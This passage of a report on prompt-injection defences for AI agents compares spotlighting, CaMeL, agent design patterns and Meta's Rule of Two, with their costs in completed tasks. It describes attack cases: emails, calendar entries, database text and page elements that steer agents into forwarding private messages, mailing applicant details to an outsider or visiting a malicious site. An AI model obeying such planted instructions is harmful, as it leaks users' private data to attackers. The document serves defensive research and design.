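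Microsoft offers deployers a detector called Prompt Shields, which checks users' messages and outside documents for attacks. It does a similar job to Meta's Prompt Guard but runs as a cloud service, so Microsoft can update it for all customers at once, and customers can't inspect or retrain it. Deployers need to test it for false alarms on their own documents.

### Marking untrusted text

Microsoft researchers also developed spotlighting, which changes outside text so the model can more easily tell it from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions. The first puts markers before and after the text, the second inserts a marker throughout it, and the third converts the whole text into a code the model can read. In each version, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to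 follow instructions in the text.

The researchers attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo while it summarised documents. With no defence, roughly 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded. Placing markers at both ends of the document cut this rate by about half, placing them throughout cut it to 3.1%, and encoding the document cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about documents instead, the rates were 8.0% with markers throughout and 1.8% with encoding.

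The paper's main result, a fall from over 50% to below 2%, therefore depends on encoding in the GPT-3.5 tests. But encoding made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary language tasks, and Hines and colleagues recommend it only for more capable models. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Placing markers throughout the text did not measurably reduce GPT-3.5's performance on four standard tests.

The attacks were also simple. All 1,000 documents contained variations of one attack, which tried to make the model reply with a single word. An attack counted as successful only if the word replaced the whole answer. The models had no tools, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that can send email.

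Hines and colleagues expected attackers to learn how the markers worked, so they suggested choosing new ones at random for each request. If a marker has five characters, each drawn from a set of 20, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible markers. This makes a marker hard to forge, but an attacker may still get the model to follow instructions in text that is correctly marked.

Google tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, it worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack, and would probably work poorly in some languages. If so, the model wasn't simply learning which text to distrust. The breaking up of trigger words also helps explain why Google's adaptive attacks, which could search for wording that survived the markers, did much better than fixed ones.

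### How CaMeL handles the email attack

Hines and colleagues compare language models to old telephone networks, which carried voices and control tones on the same line. Some callers imitated the tones to make free calls, until a later design moved the control signals to a separate channel. The researchers saw no straightforward way to build a separate channel into current models, but CaMeL creates one outside the model.

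Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). One model plans the work and never reads outside content, while a second, "quarantined" model reads that content but has no tools.

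Suppose the user asks for a summary of new mail, and a stranger's message contains hidden instructions to forward private messages. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the new messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and shows the summary to the user.
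2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and records that they came from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and writes the summary. It may obey the stranger's instructions, but it has no tool for searching or sending mail.
4. The interpreter shows the summary to the user. The planning model never sees it, so the stranger's text can't add a step to the program.

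The agent doesn't forward anything, because the program contains no step that sends mail. The stranger may still have made the summary misleading.

Security rules matter when the request itself involves sending something. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder. The program now needs a step that sends mail, and a malicious email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 design had this weakness.

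CaMeL's interpreter tracks which values came from which others. If an agent is about to send a reminder to an address it found in an email, the interpreter has a record of where the address came from. Before each tool call, it checks the rules for that tool. If the rule for sending mail allows only trusted recipients and the address is on the trusted list, the interpreter allows the agent to send the reminder. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

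The recipient rule does not protect the message's contents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can change the contents of that email, though not its recipient.

CaMeL also relies on trustworthy tool descriptions, because the planning model reads them when it writes the program. It therefore does not guarantee protection against the first WhatsApp attack, in which the tool description was malicious. It is better suited to the second, in which the injection arrived in a message.

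### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The CaMeL paper says that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Later tests supported the security claim, but agents using CaMeL completed much less ordinary work.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using five models and a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams. With CaMeL, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this fall came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (from 36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 24.6% to 0.4%). The rate fell from 1.5% to zero with Claude Fable 5, and was zero with GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

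These fixed attacks are too weak against the newest models to show much benefit from CaMeL. CaMeL could still help protect those models from attacks that nobody has tried yet, because its limits don't depend on recognising an attack.

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules on which data could go where, so these losses come from CaMeL's separation of its two models and don't include work that such rules would block.

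Two papers on rival defences report worse results for CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's low attack success rate came from runs in which the agent left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of 5,581 such runs, the agent made at most two tool calls.

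Both research teams had an interest in showing CaMeL's weaknesses, and the choice of model may explain part of the result. *MetaPermit* used MiniMax-M2.7 and says the failures depend partly on how reliably a model writes a program that CaMeL can run. The smaller losses with GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are consistent with that explanation.

Some of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from its design, because the planning model has to write the program before it sees any data. The model can prepare for several possible results, but it can't read an email and then decide what to do, so CaMeL is a poor fit for a request to do whatever Bob's email asks. Other defences also handle such tasks poorly. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that every defence it compared on GPT-4o lost a lot of usefulness when the tasks were more open-ended.

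*Kairos* (2026), a later system that also enforces security outside the model, lost less usefulness. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, it cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defense. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of user tasks under attack with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Better engineering can reduce the loss of usefulness, but defended agents still complete fewer tasks when they have to adapt to what they read.

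#### Computer use

Planning ahead is harder when an agent works through a screen, because it can't predict which windows or buttons will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs that covered many possibilities. The programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of the planned steps were fallbacks that never ran. At best, the system kept 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

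An attacker who can't add a branch can still try to influence which one the agent takes. In one test, a misleading element on a page sent the agent to a malicious site by a route that the program allowed. Foerster and colleagues explain that CaMeL's usual rules are harder to apply here because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

#### Teams of agents

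CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another, even if both use it. In a test with GPT-5.2, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of agents to send a summary of job applicants' details to a coworker. The lead agent included the summary in its instructions to a second agent, along with text that an attacker had planted in the database. The second agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so it also emailed the details to an outside address.

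The researchers proved that this weakness affects any team of agents that call each other as tools, if at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can pass results on freely. In such a team, some request will let the untrusted data change what another agent does. Their fix sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, no attacks succeeded, and task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

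Anthropic had warned NIST about a similar problem, in which an agent trusts a subagent's report more than it would trust the web page the report came from. The company thought the field was too young for anyone to prescribe a fix, and argued that dividing work among agents can also improve security by keeping untrusted content away from the rest of the system.

### Simpler designs and Meta's Rule of Two

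Deployers can separate outside text from tools without an interpreter like CaMeL's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from several universities and companies including IBM and Google, describe six designs for doing so. All follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
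| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees their results | The agent can't adapt to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | An attacker can change what the planned calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a limited answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified |
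| Two models | A model without tools reads the text, and the model with tools never sees its contents | The first model can return false values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside data, as in CaMeL | An attacker can change the data the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | It addresses only injections in the user's prompt |

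They expected that an email assistant could plan its actions in advance without becoming less useful for most requests, because untrusted mail should rarely determine which actions it takes. CaMeL's results on the AgentDojo benchmark are less encouraging, but AgentDojo also includes banking and travel tasks, and many failures occurred because models wrote poor programs.

Planning ahead also gives limited protection when the agent replies to the attacker. If a user asks the agent to answer an email using information from the inbox, searching and replying are both legitimate steps, but the attacker who sent the email may be able to make the reply include private information the user didn't mean to send.

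Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from 2025, is simpler still. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without human approval or another reliable check.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of harm, because its third property includes deleting files as well as sending data out. An email agent that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three properties, so the deployer would have to remove one or have the user approve each reply.

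CaMeL would let that agent keep all three properties because it controls which data can reach which tool. CaMeL requires special software and a capable model, whereas a deployer can apply the Rule of Two with a list of the agent's tools. But the rule is cruder, because it treats a reply to a known colleague like a message to a stranger. An agent with only two of the properties can also still do harm. For example, an agent with no private data could post an attacker's false claims in public.

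Memory poisoning also makes the rule harder to apply, because the attack arrives in one session and does its harm in a later one. Each session appears to follow the rule unless the deployer treats the agent's memory as untrusted input.

Someone also has to apply the rule to all the connected tools together. The WhatsApp server already gave the agent private messages, a way to send them, and text from strangers. A user who checked only the trivia tool would have seen no problem.

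### Whether supplying safeguards is enough

Developers have good reasons to supply safeguards and leave deployers to apply them. A rule that lets an agent email only trusted recipients works only once someone lists those recipients, and a model developer can't make that list for another company's staff. Anthropic also argues that open protocols prevent a few companies from controlling which tools agents can use. It wants trusted organisations to review tools while users remain free to connect other tools.

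This division works only if deployers can do their part. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the CaMeL paper that somebody has to write and maintain the security rules, and that users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking through such rules. A small company with no security staff will probably have more trouble.

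Optional controls are also easy to leave out. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have adopted MCP, whose specification leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to whoever builds with it. The NSA concludes that security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Anthropic told NIST that current incentives reward companies for releasing products quickly and connecting them broadly, which makes that discipline less likely.

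It makes sense for deployers to set their own lists of recipients, since they know their circumstances best, but some protections should be the same everywhere. A harness can request approval again when a tool's description changes and show the whole message in an approval box, because neither depends on the deployer's business. Anthropic can do both in Claude Desktop because it writes the harness. It has less control over other companies' products, and it can no longer change MCP alone because it gave the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in late 2025.

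Developers can also measure how effective their recommended safeguards are. OpenAI's guide gives no success rates, and Microsoft's researchers tested spotlighting against variations of one simple attack. A deployer that follows this advice carefully still has to measure the remaining risk itself.
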